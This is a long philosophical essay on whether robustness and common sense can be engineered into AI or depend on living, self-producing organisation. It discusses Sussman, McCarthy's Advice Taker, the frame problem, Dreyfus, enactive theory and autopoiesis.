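# Can robustness and common sense be built into artificial intelligence, or do they depend on living autopoietic organisation?

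## What robustness, common sense and autopoiesis mean

Robustness is a system's capacity to keep doing its job when something disturbs it. Living things are very robust. A person who injures a finger can still pick up a cup by arranging the other fingers in a way that nobody taught them, but a program that reads a supplier's price list may stop, or file nonsense, when the supplier swaps two columns. Sussman (2007), a computer scientist at MIT, gives the finger example in *Building Robust Systems* and thinks that software is brittle mainly because engineers do not yet know how to make it otherwise. Some biologists and philosophers suspect that the deeper cause is the lack of autopoiesis, the continuous self-production of living things, and they doubt that a machine without it could ever cope as organisms do. The disagreement extends to common sense, which is everyday good judgement.

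The comparison between the hand and the program is a little unfair, because primates have long injured their fingers and evolution may have prepared the hand for this accident. Whether an organism has met something new depends on what counts as preparation, so the terms need careful definition.

### Robustness of what, to what

Nobody can say whether a hand or a program is robust without first saying which function has to survive, which disturbances count and how much loss of performance is acceptable. The robustness of any system, biological or artificial, "always refers to a set of perturbations", as Ay (2020), in *Ingredients for robustness*, puts it. The collection of changes against which people designed, trained or tested a system is its disturbance set. The systems biologist Hiroaki Kitano turned the idea into a formula, which *Conditional robustness analysis for fragility discovery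 and target identification in biochemical networks* gives in this form:

R = ∫ ψ(p) ζ(p) dp

Here p is a possible disturbance, ψ(p) is its probability, and ζ(p) is a score for how well the system keeps the chosen capability under it. Suppose a delivery robot works perfectly in rain and fails completely in snow. It scores 0.9 in a town where nine out of ten bad days are rainy and the tenth is snowy, but the same robot scores 0.5 in a town where half the bad days are snowy.

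No system is robust to everything, and Ay reviews a mathematical result that gives the exact reason. The model is a single unit that receives n inputs and produces an output, and a disturbance removes some of the inputs. If any subset of inputs can vanish, the output can stay the same only if the unit ignores its inputs altogether. If at most k can vanish at once, the output can still depend on the inputs, but it must be the same for any two occurring input patterns that differ in k places or fewer, and therefore along any chain of such patterns. This kind of robustness reduces sensitivity in cells as well as in circuits. For example, if three sensors always agree, only the patterns 000 and 111 occur. These differ in three places, so the unit can lose any two sensors and still tell them apart. If 001 and 011 also occur, a chain of single differences connects 000 to 111, and a unit whose output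 must stay the same after losing any one sensor has to give the same output for all four patterns.

A robust system preserves a function. *The bottom–up approach to defining life* contrasts this with homeostasis, which preserves a state, such as a steady body temperature. The two often conflict. A runner's heart rate, for example, climbs steeply so that the supply of oxygen can keep up. *On the functional diversity of dynamical behaviour in genetic and metabolic feedback* makes the same point about cells, which can maintain a function by switching between states, some of them unstable.

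Reliability is narrower than robustness. A reliable lift keeps working under the loads and temperatures in its specification, but its reliability doesn't tell us how it will behave outside them. Adaptation, in which the system itself changes, is one of several ways to stay robust. Ay mentions another, niche construction, in which an organism alters its surroundings so that fewer disturbances reach it. Self-repair is also only a means, and a system can be robust without it. Sussman observes that a person who has lost a kidney does not grow a new one but suffers no obvious incapacity, because the body has far more kidney than it needs. A system that does repair itself may be robust only to certain kinds of damage. High-quality operating systems, for example, include "salvagers" that find broken structures in the file system and rebuild them from redundant information, but they repair only the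 kinds of damage that programmers had in mind when they wrote the checks.

Sussman's own definition is stricter than any of these. He calls a system robust if it behaves acceptably in a larger class of situations than its designers anticipated. This definition needs widening to cover organisms, which have no designers, and learning programs, which get much of their behaviour from training. In the widened sense, a system has general robustness if it behaves acceptably in a larger class of situations than its designers, training or ancestry prepared it for.

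It is not always clear whether a designer "anticipated" a situation. An engineer who fits a spare pump expects that the first pump may fail, without listing the reasons. If a flood stops the first pump and the spare takes over, one can argue either way about whether the engineer anticipated the flood. A sceptic about machines will be tempted to say after every success that the designer anticipated the situation. Sussman also writes that the most robust systems are those that people can adapt to new situations with minor changes, but if a programmer has to make the change, the robustness belongs to the program and the programmer together.

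### Two meanings of common sense

The best-known early attempt to define common sense for a machine came from John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. In *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy (1960) proposed the Advice Taker, a program that would reason with sentences in a formal language, so that a person could improve its behaviour by telling it things. He defined the program as having common sense if it deduced for itself "a sufficiently wide class of immediate consequences" of what it was told and what it already knew. He had presented the idea at a symposium in Teddington, England, which he and Minsky date to November 1958 in a progress report for MIT.

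His example is a trip to the airport. The program starts with the facts that the traveller is at a desk, the desk and the car are at home, and the home and the airport are in the county. A rule makes "at" transitive, so a traveller at the desk is also at home. Other rules allow the traveller to walk between two points in a walkable place and, once in the car, to drive between two points in a drivable one. Home is walkable and the county is drivable. The goal is written want(at(I, airport)). With a few general rules for chaining actions together, the program deduces that walking to the car and then driving would bring the traveller to the airport, and it issues the first command, do(go(desk, car, walking)).

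The deduction is easy once the sixteen premises are in one list. McCarthy knew this, and wrote that any intelligence the program had would lie in the procedures that choose the list. In his sketch of those procedures, the program looks for facts stored under the goal of being at the airport, then under the goal of being at any place, then under the general idea of wanting something.

In the discussion printed with the paper, the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel objected that a taxi might be cheaper, that the traveller might cancel the flight, and that the right action depends on the time, which the premises leave out. He did not think a program could divide all the facts in the universe into the relevant and the irrelevant for any given problem. McCarthy replied that he had meant the example as a way of studying the reasoning. He thought the conceptual difficulties already arose at that level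 of complexity, and that whoever solved them there could easily add more.

Behind this exchange are two things that still go by one name. Common sense can mean a stock of everyday knowledge together with the inferences it supports, and it can mean the practical judgement that picks out what matters in the situation at hand. Bauer (2024), in *AI with Common Sense*, distinguishes eight concepts of common sense, among them a shared stock of knowledge to reason from and a "judgment call" that falls between intuition and formal reasoning. His case for treating the judgement separately is that a formal model helps only after somebody has chosen it, and where several models would fit, the choice among them is not a further piece of formal analysis. Bauer places most AI research with the stock of knowledge. (He also writes that McCarthy and Minsky had already written the Advice Taker; McCarthy's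 paper describes a program that nobody had yet begun to code.)

*Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest recent treatment of the practical judgement, which it calls the problem of relevance. Before an organism can apply any rule of inference, it has to turn an ill-defined situation into a well-defined problem. The paper finds a minimal form of this ability in bacteria. A bacterium that swims towards nutrients and away from toxins responds to what is good or bad for it without any stock of statements. Conversely, a machine could answer thousands of questions about cars and taxis and still be prone to send the traveller to a car with a flat tyre. High scores on questions about everyday facts are therefore good evidence of the stock but weaker evidence of the judgement. Common sense in the full sense includes both, and is everyday competence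 in judging what matters, what follows and what to do in ordinary, loosely defined situations.

### Small and large worlds

McCarthy's description of the world did not include Bar-Hillel's taxi. A world is small if all its possibilities are specified in advance, either one by one or through rules that generate them, and large otherwise. McCarthy mentions Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which learned to adjust the weights it gave to various features of a position. Checkers is a small world even though it has far more positions than Samuel could have inspected, because its rules determine what all of them are.

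A trip to the airport is different because a strike, an expired passport or a child's fever might each turn out to matter, and they share no property by which one could have looked them up beforehand. Jaeger and colleagues argue that no one can specify in advance the set of features that might be relevant in a large world. This limits Kitano's formula, which gives a score only when one can say which disturbances p ranges over. Disturbances that nobody has thought of have no assigned probability and so are left out of the integral, but a claim of general robustness is about how a system copes with those disturbances.

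Jaeger and colleagues go further and claim that every algorithm is confined to a small world, because it runs inside a formal vocabulary that a programmer supplied. This claim about machines needs its own argument, since one can accept the distinction between small and large worlds without accepting it. A camera's pixels are also a fixed vocabulary, but that doesn't mean the person who chose them foresaw everything the camera would photograph.

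### Autopoiesis

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self" and "making", in 1972. They defined an autopoietic system as a network of processes that produces components meeting two conditions (quoted in full in Connor and Defant, 2026, *The Minary Primitive of Computational Autopoiesis*). The components must continuously regenerate, through their interactions, the network that produced them, and they must make that network a concrete unit in space, marked off from its surroundings. Maturana and Varela called such a system a machine, and counted living cells as machines of this kind.

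A cell's metabolism turns food into proteins and other large molecules. These work only in a suitable internal medium, which the membrane maintains by controlling what passes in and out through its pumps and channels. Those pumps and channels are proteins made by the metabolism, which also supplies the material for the rest of the membrane. Each part therefore helps to produce the others, a mutual dependence that theorists call organisational closure. Jaeger and colleagues, who take their version of this picture from the biochemist Jan-Hendrik Hofmeyr, point out that no part can start alone, because each needs the others to be working already. Living cells avoid this problem by inheriting a running system from a parent cell.

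A car factory is allopoietic, meaning that it makes something other than itself. Its presses and walls come from elsewhere, and making cars does not renew them. The factory would still be allopoietic if an excellent crew repaired it with ready-made parts. A cell also takes in raw material, but it makes its own parts. Candle flames and hurricanes are intermediate cases. They maintain a pattern by drawing energy from their surroundings, but Jaeger and colleagues do not count them as autopoietic because they do not make the materials they consist of.

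How far the term applies beyond chemistry is debatable. Connor and Defant class neural networks as allopoietic because an external objective shapes them, and offer a program called Minary as a candidate for the first provably autopoietic building block in computing. In Minary, a group of evaluators repeatedly corrects its own running averages, and outside signals cancel out of the corrections algebraically. Connor and Defant prove that the averages settle into a stable distribution. But the evaluators and their competencies stay as the programmer set them, so it is hard to see in what sense the system makes its own components.

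Even in a cell, autopoiesis is a different property from robustness. The definition requires the network to keep regenerating itself, but does not require it to survive any particular shock. A cell that bursts in fresh water was autopoietic until it burst. Jaeger and colleagues therefore add adaptivity, an organism's ability to regulate its own state relative to the limits within which it can live.

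### Four claims about dependence on life

The claim that robustness or common sense depends on life can mean four different things, and some people who seem to disagree about it are defending different versions.

The boldest claim is that autopoiesis is necessary, so that nothing without it can have general robustness or common sense. A single clear counterexample would refute it. Its supporters cannot establish it by listing machines that failed, because the next design may succeed. They need an argument about what every machine without autopoiesis must lack. Jaeger and colleagues argue that relevance exists only for a being with goals of its own, and that such goals come from having to keep oneself alive. They also accept that algorithms can mimic the judgement of relevance, which complicates any test, because they could call a machine that performed well a good imitation. That reply fails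 for robustness, because an imitation that keeps a function going under disturbance is robust. The reply is more convincing when the claim is about agency, meaning whether the machine acts for reasons of its own, because performance alone may tell us little about that.

Autopoiesis might also be sufficient, so that anything that produces itself is robust or has at least the beginnings of common sense. Fragile or inflexible organisms count against this claim. Jaeger and colleagues concede that their bacterium has few alternative courses of action and that, outside the laboratory, the top of a sugar gradient does not always hold much food, so if the bacterium has common sense, it has very little. Chemists who built a self-producing system from scratch could test the claim directly by exposing the system to disturbances they had not designed it to handle.

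A much weaker, historical claim is that general robustness on Earth arose in living things, and that autopoiesis was part of how it arose. Evidence for or against this comes mostly from comparative biology and research on the origin of life, rather than experiments with robots. An engineer can accept the claim and still try to build a thoroughly robust machine, since building one would not make the claim false.

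Finally, self-production may be the easiest but not the only way to achieve general robustness. Testing this would mean building systems for the same function with and without self-production, exposing them to the same disturbances, and comparing the design effort, energy and time each needed. Sussman gives a suggestive figure of about a gigabyte for the human genome, which he describes as vastly smaller than the specifications of a major operating system. This comparison somewhat understates what biology requires, because a genome does nothing without a cell to read it and, as Sussman notes, a human takes some years to become functional.

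## The view that general robustness needs a living organisation

People who think that general robustness needs a living organisation start from the fact that a spam filter can work badly for years without being harmed, while a cell that works badly for long dies and falls apart. Their argument has five steps.

1. An organism must keep producing itself or cease to exist. This is partly a definition, since theorists of autopoiesis define living things this way, and partly empirical, since biologists can check whether cells fit the definition.
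2. Some states are therefore good or bad for the organism itself. This is an inference from what keeps an organism going to what has value for it.
3. The organism therefore has a standard of failure that no designer supplied. This inference adds only the empirical fact that nobody designed organisms.
4. With a standard of its own, the organism can respond to threats that nobody listed. This is an inference to an empirical conclusion, so experiments could count against it.
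5. A machine that does not produce itself has no such standard, and so it cannot respond to unlisted threats. This combines a claim about where machines get their goals with an inference about what they cannot do without goals of their own.

Without the last step, the argument would show only that organisms have general robustness, and machines might still get it by another route.

The philosopher and biologist Johannes Jaeger, first author on the relevance work, defends the claims about goals at length in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023). He argues that algorithms cannot be agents and therefore cannot achieve general intelligence. Robustness is not his main subject, but he counts dealing with ambiguous and ill-defined situations as part of general intelligence, and this ability is close to general robustness.

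### Constraints that build further constraints

In this literature, a constraint is something that steers a process and comes out of it unchanged. River banks constrain the water between them. An enzyme constrains a chemical reaction by bringing molecules together to react, and can then do so again. In organisms, unusually, the constraints build one another. In *The Cyborg Myth*, Jaeger (2026) calls such constraints processors and follows them through three processes in a cell.

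Enzymes guide how amino acids join into chains. The milieu, the medium inside the cell, guides how those chains fold into working proteins. Transporters in the membrane guide the movement of molecules in and out of the cell, which keeps the milieu suitable. Enzymes and transporters are themselves folded proteins, so the organisational closure of a cell is a closure of constraints.

A heating system with a thermostat also contains a loop, because the heater warms the sensor and the sensor switches off the heater, but neither makes the other. Jaeger distinguishes this kind of feedback, which regulates processes that already exist, from closure, in which each process depends on the others for its existence, as in a cell.

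He also argues that nobody can list in advance all the states a cell might enter, and that the cell remakes its own rules as it goes along, because folding and the milieu are defined in a circle. Folding depends on the milieu and the milieu depends on folded proteins, so a definition of either has to mention the other. He compares this with the phrase "the biggest fish in the pond", which picks out a fish by referring to a group that includes it. If he is right, this would help to explain how organisms meet new threats. Whether the mathematics supports him is part of the dispute over building life in a computer. Even if it does, an unpredictable response need not be a good one, since a tumour cell also does things that a model of healthy tissue leaves out.

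### Doing better or worse while still alive

A network is either autopoietic or not, depending on whether it regenerates itself, so a cell with food for an hour is exactly as autopoietic as a cell with food for a week. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo argued in *Autopoiesis, adaptivity, teleology, agency* (2005) that this definition can account for death but not for hunger, illness or recovery.

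Di Paolo therefore added adaptivity. An adaptive system can, in some circumstances, tell whether a change is carrying it towards or away from the limits of its viability, and it acts to turn harmful changes into harmless ones. In simplified notation, let d be the distance from the system's present state to the nearest limit beyond which it cannot live. Bare autopoiesis distinguishes only d > 0 from d = 0. An adaptive system responds to whether d is growing or shrinking while d is still positive, so it can succeed or fail by degrees.

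The standard example is a bacterium in a sugar solution. Villalobos and Ward (2015), in *Living Systems*, quote a version by the philosopher Evan Thompson, who took it from Varela. The bacterium tumbles until it happens to point in a direction in which the sugar gets stronger, and then it swims forward. Thompson argues that sucrose is food only for something whose metabolism can use it.

Bare autopoiesis can explain why sugar is food for the bacterium, but not why more sugar is better. A bacterium that drifted without steering would still produce itself, and sugar would still be its food. As long as it stayed alive, the definition would not rank a rich spot above a poor one. Di Paolo explains this preference by the bacterium's steering. The bacterium compares the current sugar concentration with that of a moment ago, and tumbles less often when the concentration is rising. If d is its energy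 reserve, it acts on a downward trend before the reserve runs out.

However, the bacterium senses sugar, not d. Suppose a chemist adds a harmless molecule that fits the sugar receptor but cannot feed the cell. If the steering depends on the receptor alone, the bacterium will swim towards the molecule while its reserve runs down. It is regulating a proxy that usually rises and falls with its viability. The distance d is also much easier to write down than to measure in a real organism. According to *Toward aitiopoietic cognition* (2025), which also traces the goals of organisms to survival, the mathematical modelling of such goals is still at a very early stage.

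### Why a computer's goals come from outside

Jaeger holds that any organism's first goal is to go on existing, and that nobody gave it that goal. It also has to act in ways that suit its surroundings. He therefore credits even a bacterium with predictive models of a sort, meaning mechanisms that work because of what usually follows from its actions and that need no thought or intention. He argues that an algorithm always gets its goals from outside, although people can set them very indirectly. A language model's task of continuing text is so broad that one may forget that somebody set it.

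His other main argument concerns software and hardware. A general-purpose computer can run any program because its circuits stay the same, but this also means that the program cannot build or renew them. In a cell, DNA specifies proteins, and some of those proteins attach to the DNA and control which genes are active, so the code and the cell's body keep remaking each other. Jaeger calls this union of code and body semiotic closure, a term from the theoretical biologist Howard Pattee. He thinks that robots and computer networks still lack it, because the software in each unit does not change the hardware.

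One could try to make a program self-producing by putting a chip factory under its control. Jaeger replies that something has to make the factory's machines, and something else has to make the machines that made those, so people must step in somewhere. This regress shows that somebody must start such a system, but not that anybody must keep supplying its functions. Cells avoid the regress because their parts make one another and each cell inherits working parts from its parent. A factory would avoid it in the same way if people started it once and it then made all its own replacement parts.

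He ties agency to the way a system is organised, whatever its material. In *The Cyborg Myth* he allows that chemistries quite unlike our own might support life, although he thinks that today's metal and silicon are probably too rigid. In the podcast interview *Agency and the Cyborg Myth* (Brain Inspired, 2026), he also agrees that people could in principle build a device with some judgement of its own, but he thinks this is very far off and would need a radically different design.

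Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, are less willing to separate the organisation from the material. A hammer can be made of various materials as long as it still drives nails, but they argue that an organism's functions are inseparable from its proteins, membranes and DNA. They add that organisms have a history, since each comes from an earlier organism, whereas a flame can start wherever conditions are right.

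Soto and Sonnenschein require more of an agent than self-maintenance. It must also act on its surroundings for its own benefit, anticipate outcomes when choosing among options, and be able to fail. The simplest thing that meets these conditions is a single cell. A virus does not, because it can do nothing without a host cell, and neither does an ecosystem, although it contains agents. Soto and Sonnenschein then ask whether an artificial agent or its creator would judge the agent's success. If the creator does, the standard of success is the creator's and so, in their view, is the agency. They conclude that machines are unlikely to develop their own agency, but they do not rule it out.

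### Mistakes and malfunctions

Soto and Sonnenschein also recall the French anatomist Xavier Bichat's observation that physical objects such as rocks and planets do not get ill. The philosopher Georges Canguilhem took this further and held that pathology exists in organisms but not in machines. On this view, a machine is broken only in the sense that it fails to do what somebody wanted.

Put more sharply, the contrast is that organisms make mistakes, whereas machines only malfunction. The philosopher David Oderberg comes close to saying this in *Life makes mistakes*, where he observes that if animals were automata, as Descartes described them, they could break down but could not get anything wrong.

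*Biological mistakes* (Oderberg, Hill and colleagues, 2026) sets out the full theory and defines a mistake more carefully, as an action by a system that threatens its correct function in its environment, or the correct function of one of its parts or of a larger whole to which it belongs. An action threatens a function if it causes a state of affairs inconsistent with that function, or would do so unless something broke the causal link, so a mistake need not end in damage. But a mistake must be something the system does, so the dinosaurs made no mistake when the meteorite struck. The theory calls what happened to them a mere failure.

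Oderberg and colleagues' favourite example is a broody hen that tries to hatch a golf ball. The hen is healthy and all her organs work, so she is making a mistake rather than malfunctioning. They call the mistake unavoidable because hens cannot perceive the difference between an egg and something roughly like one.

Software can go wrong in the same way. A spam filter that runs exactly as its programmer wrote it may still throw away a job offer, which is a mistake by its user's standard. Oderberg and colleagues accept such cases in a footnote, where they write that artefacts can make mistakes by reference to the living thing that made or uses them. The slogan is therefore wrong even on the theory that seems to support it. Living things and artefacts still differ in where the standard for a mistake comes from.

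The hen is also a problem for the argument from self-production. Sitting on a golf ball does not greatly endanger her life, and she goes on producing herself, but she fails to reproduce. Jaeger similarly notes that some organisms sacrifice themselves for offspring or relatives, an exception to the rule that organisms aim first to stay alive. He explains most of these cases by the evolutionary benefit to kin, whereas Oderberg thinks that an organism's flourishing is more than its success in leaving offspring. On either account, some of the standards by which an organism can go wrong do not come from its need to keep producing itself.

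### Self-production without purposes

Maturana himself did not think that autopoiesis gave organisms purposes or values. He saw living things as natural phenomena like any others, and thought scientists should not attribute goals, choices or norms to them. Villalobos and Ward use his theory against the enactive school, which includes Varela, Thompson and Di Paolo. Enactive theorists hold that mind begins in the activity by which an organism keeps itself alive, and that this activity turns neutral surroundings into a world of things that matter.

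Thompson contrasts organisms, which determine their own behaviour, with machines such as bank machines, which people control from outside. Maturana sees no such contrast, because he thinks every physical system responds according to its own structure. Pressing a button on a tape recorder triggers the music, but the recorder's structure determines how it responds, so in this sense a tape recorder determines its own behaviour as much as a bacterium does.

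Villalobos and Ward argue that closure does not introduce purposes either. An animal's movements change what it senses, and what it senses changes its movements, forming a loop that passes through its surroundings. They compare this loop to a circle, which, unlike an arrow, has no starting point and does not point at anything. An observer may pick out one stretch of the loop as the environment and describe the rest as directed at it, but the direction comes from the observer's choice.

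Enactive theorists answer that sugar matters to the bacterium because the bacterium depends on some parts of its surroundings and not on others. Villalobos and Ward reply that a candle flame needs oxygen but not nitrogen or argon, yet nobody concludes that the flame values oxygen. Selective dependence is therefore not enough for purpose, and neither is a closed loop. The two together might be enough, but enactive theorists would have to explain why.

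This is a good objection to one route from self-production to values. Villalobos and Ward do not claim that the enactive view is false, and they deliberately leave out adaptivity. Their circle is a loop of sensing and moving, whereas Jaeger's loop consists of constraints that make one another. An enactive theorist can therefore say that Jaeger's loop has a boundary that no observer has to choose. The bacterium makes its membrane and enzymes, but the sugar solution does not make them and would still be there if the bacterium died. The bacterium also changes its swimming as the sugar gets weaker, whereas the flame does not regulate its burning to make the wax last.

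These replies establish a real difference between a bacterium and a flame. It is less clear that they establish that sugar is good for the bacterium, because Maturana could accept every fact about the regulation without calling sugar "good". A thermostat also detects a trend and corrects it. An enactive theorist will reply that somebody chose the thermostat's setting, whereas nobody chose the point at which a bacterium dies. But if "good for the bacterium" means only "helps it to stay alive", then the move from self-production to value is a fairly harmless definition. That may be all the argument about robustness needs, because robustness requires a function to preserve, and staying alive can be that function whether or not it has value in some deeper sense.

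### From a standard to a remedy

Even if organisms have a standard of failure that no designer supplied, it does not follow that they can respond to threats that nobody listed. When a person is asleep in a room filling with carbon monoxide, their life is at stake, but the gas has no smell and the body gives no reliable warning. The hen has a standard for what she should sit on, but she cannot apply it to a golf ball. To cope with a threat, a system has to detect that something is going wrong and find a better response in time, and having a standard of failure does not guarantee that it can do either.

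Having something at stake may therefore explain why robustness matters to an organism without explaining how the organism comes to be robust. A small robot could steer as the bacterium does, using a sugar sensor, a memory of the last few seconds and a propeller. At first, a technician recharges it every hour, however badly it steers. If the technician then leaves, the robot must find sugar to fuel itself or run down for good. It now has something like a stake, but its sensor, memory and propeller are the same, so it will handle a new obstacle no better or worse than before. An enactive theorist may object that a flat battery is not death, because the robot's body remains, but the robot would not steer any better if its body also began to decay.

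In the Brain Inspired interview, Jaeger says that nothing is good or bad for a thing that does not have to work to keep existing. If he is right, the robot's success did not matter to the robot while the technician was there. But this does not explain why the robot steered as well as it did.

Stakes explain more over many generations. Lineages that respond badly to danger die out, so the survivors inherit good responses to the dangers their ancestors met. General robustness also requires coping with new dangers, and some inherited responses help with those because they are not specific to any one threat. When the interviewer remarks that a brain can compensate for lost tissue, Jaeger agrees and adds that the products of evolution are highly redundant, which gives them more leeway than an optimised artefact. Redundancy is a good explanation of why the brain copes, but engineers can build redundant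 systems too.

Enactive theorists have a better reply, which starts from adaptivity. Nobody can list everything that might kill a cell, but many of those things would lower its energy supply, so a cell that monitors its energy can detect a threat without identifying it. Suppose a bacterium steers by its own energy level instead of by a sugar receptor, and drifts into a poison that none of its ancestors ever met. As the poison slows its metabolism, the bacterium tumbles more often, changing direction until its energy recovers, and then keeps going. It escapes an unlisted threat without identifying it, and its response depends on an internal standard.

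This strategy works only if the poison acts slowly and some nearby place is better. It also does not require self-production. A robot could monitor its battery or its performance and try something else whenever the reading fell. W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist, built an electrical machine on a similar principle in the 1940s, and it had no metabolism. The case is therefore evidence that an internal standard can help with threats that were not listed in advance, and that a system does not have to be alive to use one.

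An enactive theorist might then say that the robot's standard will eventually fail because it is only a score that somebody chose. A cleaning robot that counts the dust it collects may go on collecting dust in a burning house, but survival is a standard that applies in every situation. That is true, but organisms do not sense survival directly. They respond to sweetness, pain, breathlessness and other signs that accompanied survival or reproduction in the past, and these can mislead in new conditions, as the golf ball misleads the hen. Organisms may have more such signs than today's robots, and the signs may check one another better. This would be a difference in the number and arrangement of sensors, which a designer could try to reproduce.

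The most direct link between living organisation and robustness is self-renewal, which has little to do with stakes. A robot's monitor can itself fail, and if it fails in a way the designer did not foresee, the robot may have no means of restoring it. A second monitor could watch the first, but then something has to maintain the second. In a cell with organisational closure, every constraint is subject to renewal, including the enzymes that carry out repairs. The cell can replace a worn part without diagnosing why it wore out, as long as enough of the cycle of renewal is still running. This would be a great advantage for a machine that had to work for a century without technicians.

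The same mutual dependence also spreads damage. If the transporters stop, the milieu drifts, proteins fold badly, and soon the cell cannot make new transporters. Jaeger says that an organism has to replace its parts while it is running, and he thinks that any interruption would be lethal. He overstates this a little, since bacterial spores and frozen embryos can stop nearly all their chemistry and restart it later. But an active cell usually cannot, whereas a technician can switch off a computer, replace a failed part and switch it on again. Organisational closure therefore protects a system well against gradual wear in unpredictable places, but leaves it badly exposed to anything that stops the whole cycle at once.

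## The view that common sense cannot be specified in advance

Many critics of AI argue that nobody could list or formalise in advance everything a program would need to judge ordinary situations well. Most versions of this argument do not claim that a thinker must be alive. If these critics are right, a machine might still have common sense, as long as it did not get it from a specification.

### The frame problem

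Suppose a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard and puts it on a table. Like classical AI programs, it works from a database of sentences about the world, which record facts such as the locations of the cup and teapot, the cup's colour and the room's temperature. It has to update the database after each action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* uses a robot like this to explain two difficulties, both called the frame problem.

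McCarthy and his colleague Patrick Hayes described the original difficulty in 1969. A designer can state the effect of moving something with a rule:

Position(x, p) holds after Move(x, p)

From this rule the robot can deduce that the cup is now on the table. It cannot deduce that the cup is still white, because the rule leaves open whether moving a cup changes its colour. The designer can close the gap with a second rule, known as a frame axiom:

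Colour(x, c) holds after Move(x, p), if Colour(x, c) held beforehand

Most actions leave most properties unchanged, so a robot with M actions and N properties needs almost M × N of these axioms. With 50 actions and 200 properties, the designer has to write nearly 10,000 rules, each stating that a particular action does not change a particular property.

It would be much better to have a single default rule that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence otherwise. Classical logic cannot express this rule, because adding premises never removes a conclusion. But the robot must stop concluding that the cup is white if it learns that the cup was dipped in paint. Logicians therefore developed systems in which new information can cancel an old conclusion. These systems had trouble with simultaneous actions and indirect effects, but according to the encyclopedia, the technical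 problem is now more or less solved.

If there was a spoon in the cup, the default wrongly leaves the spoon in the cupboard. The designer can add a rule that contents travel with their containers, but then the robot has to check whether the cup contained anything. It could also check whether the cup was propping up a plate or hiding the sugar. If it goes through its whole database every time it turns a motor, it will hardly move. If it updates only the facts that bear directly on its goal, as most classical programs did, it will be fast but will lose track of the spoon. Labelling facts as irrelevant does not help much, because the robot has to look at a fact to label it. In *Cognitive Wheels*, Dennett imagines a robot that is still adding items to its list of things to ignore when a bomb goes off.

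Which facts are worth checking also depends on the task. When the robot is making tea, it matters that the cup is within reach of the teapot, and when it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf where the cup stood is now bare. A designer could write down what is relevant in each context, but the robot would then need rules for recognising contexts, and those rules would have to rely on features that are relevant only in some wider context. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this a regress of contexts.

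Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, considers the philosophers' wider problem only superficially related to McCarthy's. He may be right that the two should not share a name, but a robot lifting a cup still has to take account of the spoon in it. Dennett thinks the wider problem is "everyone's problem", because any explanation of how a person makes a midnight snack must say how the right facts come to bear in time. People solve it well enough to show that there is some physical way of solving it, which limits what the frame problem can prove against machines. People also solve it imperfectly. Many have lifted a cup and heard a spoon fall, and a robot that did the same and then picked up the spoon would have done about as well.

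### A background that is not a set of facts

Dreyfus thought that the mistake was to start from facts at all. A waiter carrying a full cup across a crowded room sees a gap and turns his shoulder without looking up any facts. Drawing on the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, Dreyfus held that such skilled coping rests on a background of bodily skills, habits and shared practices. He denied that this background was a set of facts that nobody had yet recorded. If the waiter tries to record part of it as a rule, such as "keep clear of people who are about to stand up", he still needs his skill to tell who is about to stand up. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, reports that Dreyfus blamed the frame problem partly on the assumption that representations guide intelligent behaviour.

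The list of facts would also have no obvious end. In The New Atlantis' *Can Machines Have Common Sense?*, William Hasselberger lists some that he knows about his coffee mug: it would break if he dropped it from the window but not onto the carpet, it would hold a handful of batteries, and it weighs less than Saturn. He had never thought of most of these before writing the essay. When a draught blows in through the window, the only fact about the mug that matters is that it can hold down his papers.

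Dennett's account of the midnight snack contains a good reply to part of this view. He does not notice himself planning the snack, but he would have acted differently if he had heard that the turkey was poisoned or the knife was too fragile to spread mayonnaise. Something in him must therefore be sensitive to such information. Dreyfus could agree and still deny that the information takes the form of sentences, but machines do not have to store it as sentences either. Conscious Entities' *global workspace beats frame problem* (2010) reports a similar point by the cognitive scientists Murray Shanahan and Bernard Baars, that the frame problem arose in systems that could draw conclusions only by formal logic. A neural network stores what it has learned in the strengths of its connections, and nobody has to write the facts down first.

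In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, Dreyfus and his brother Stuart contrasted the idea of computers that manipulate symbols with the idea of computers that model the brain. They had more sympathy with brain models, but argued that a network would generalise as people do only if it shared human needs and had a body like ours. This argument links human common sense to human lives but not specifically to metabolism. It also allows that a machine with a different body could have its own common sense, which might seem odd to people but serve the machine well.

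Dreyfus was less impressed by the robots that the engineer Rodney Brooks built in the 1980s, which reacted directly to their surroundings without a central database. He said that they avoided the frame problem instead of solving it, because they responded to a few fixed features whatever the context. That criticism of the robots is fair, but it does not show that a learning machine could never become sensitive to context. Dreyfus's argument is therefore much stronger against an encyclopedia of common sense than against learning.

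### Breakdown

Terry Winograd came to a similar view from inside AI. According to *Siri Who Is Terry Winograd* in strategy+business, he wrote one of the field's seminal programs as a graduate student at MIT in the late 1960s, then moved to California and went deeper into philosophy. His program, SHRDLU, answered questions about blocks on a simulated table and moved them on request. In *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), Winograd and Fernando Flores argued that a program's designers fix in advance what can count as a problem for it.

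Winograd and Flores took the idea of breakdown from Heidegger. A carpenter who is hammering well attends to the work and hardly notices the hammer. If the head works loose, the hammer becomes an object with a property, looseness, that needs attention. A breakdown is a moment when something a person took for granted comes into view, though it need not be a disaster. What comes into view depends on what the person was doing. Someone using the same hammer to hold a door open would have no breakdown when the head came loose.

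Winograd and Flores took from Maturana an account of how something can act well without an internal description of its surroundings. Maturana held that a history of interactions changes an organism's structure until its responses suit its surroundings, a process he called structural coupling. In his view, when an observer says that a frog knows where a fly is, this knowledge belongs to the observer's description, and the frog just has a nervous system that sends its tongue in the right direction. Winograd and Flores used this idea to argue against the assumption that thinking consists in manipulating representations. They did not need the further claim that only living things can fit their surroundings in this way.

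A programmer, by contrast, begins by dividing a task into objects, properties and operations, and the program can detect only the problems that this division allows. Take the program that files nonsense when a supplier swaps two columns of a price list. Suppose the columns are price and quantity, and the program checks only for missing or negative prices. The swapped entries are all still positive numbers, so the program detects no problem and files washers at 5,000 dollars each. A clerk would probably notice that the price was wrong, even without having seen swapped columns before.

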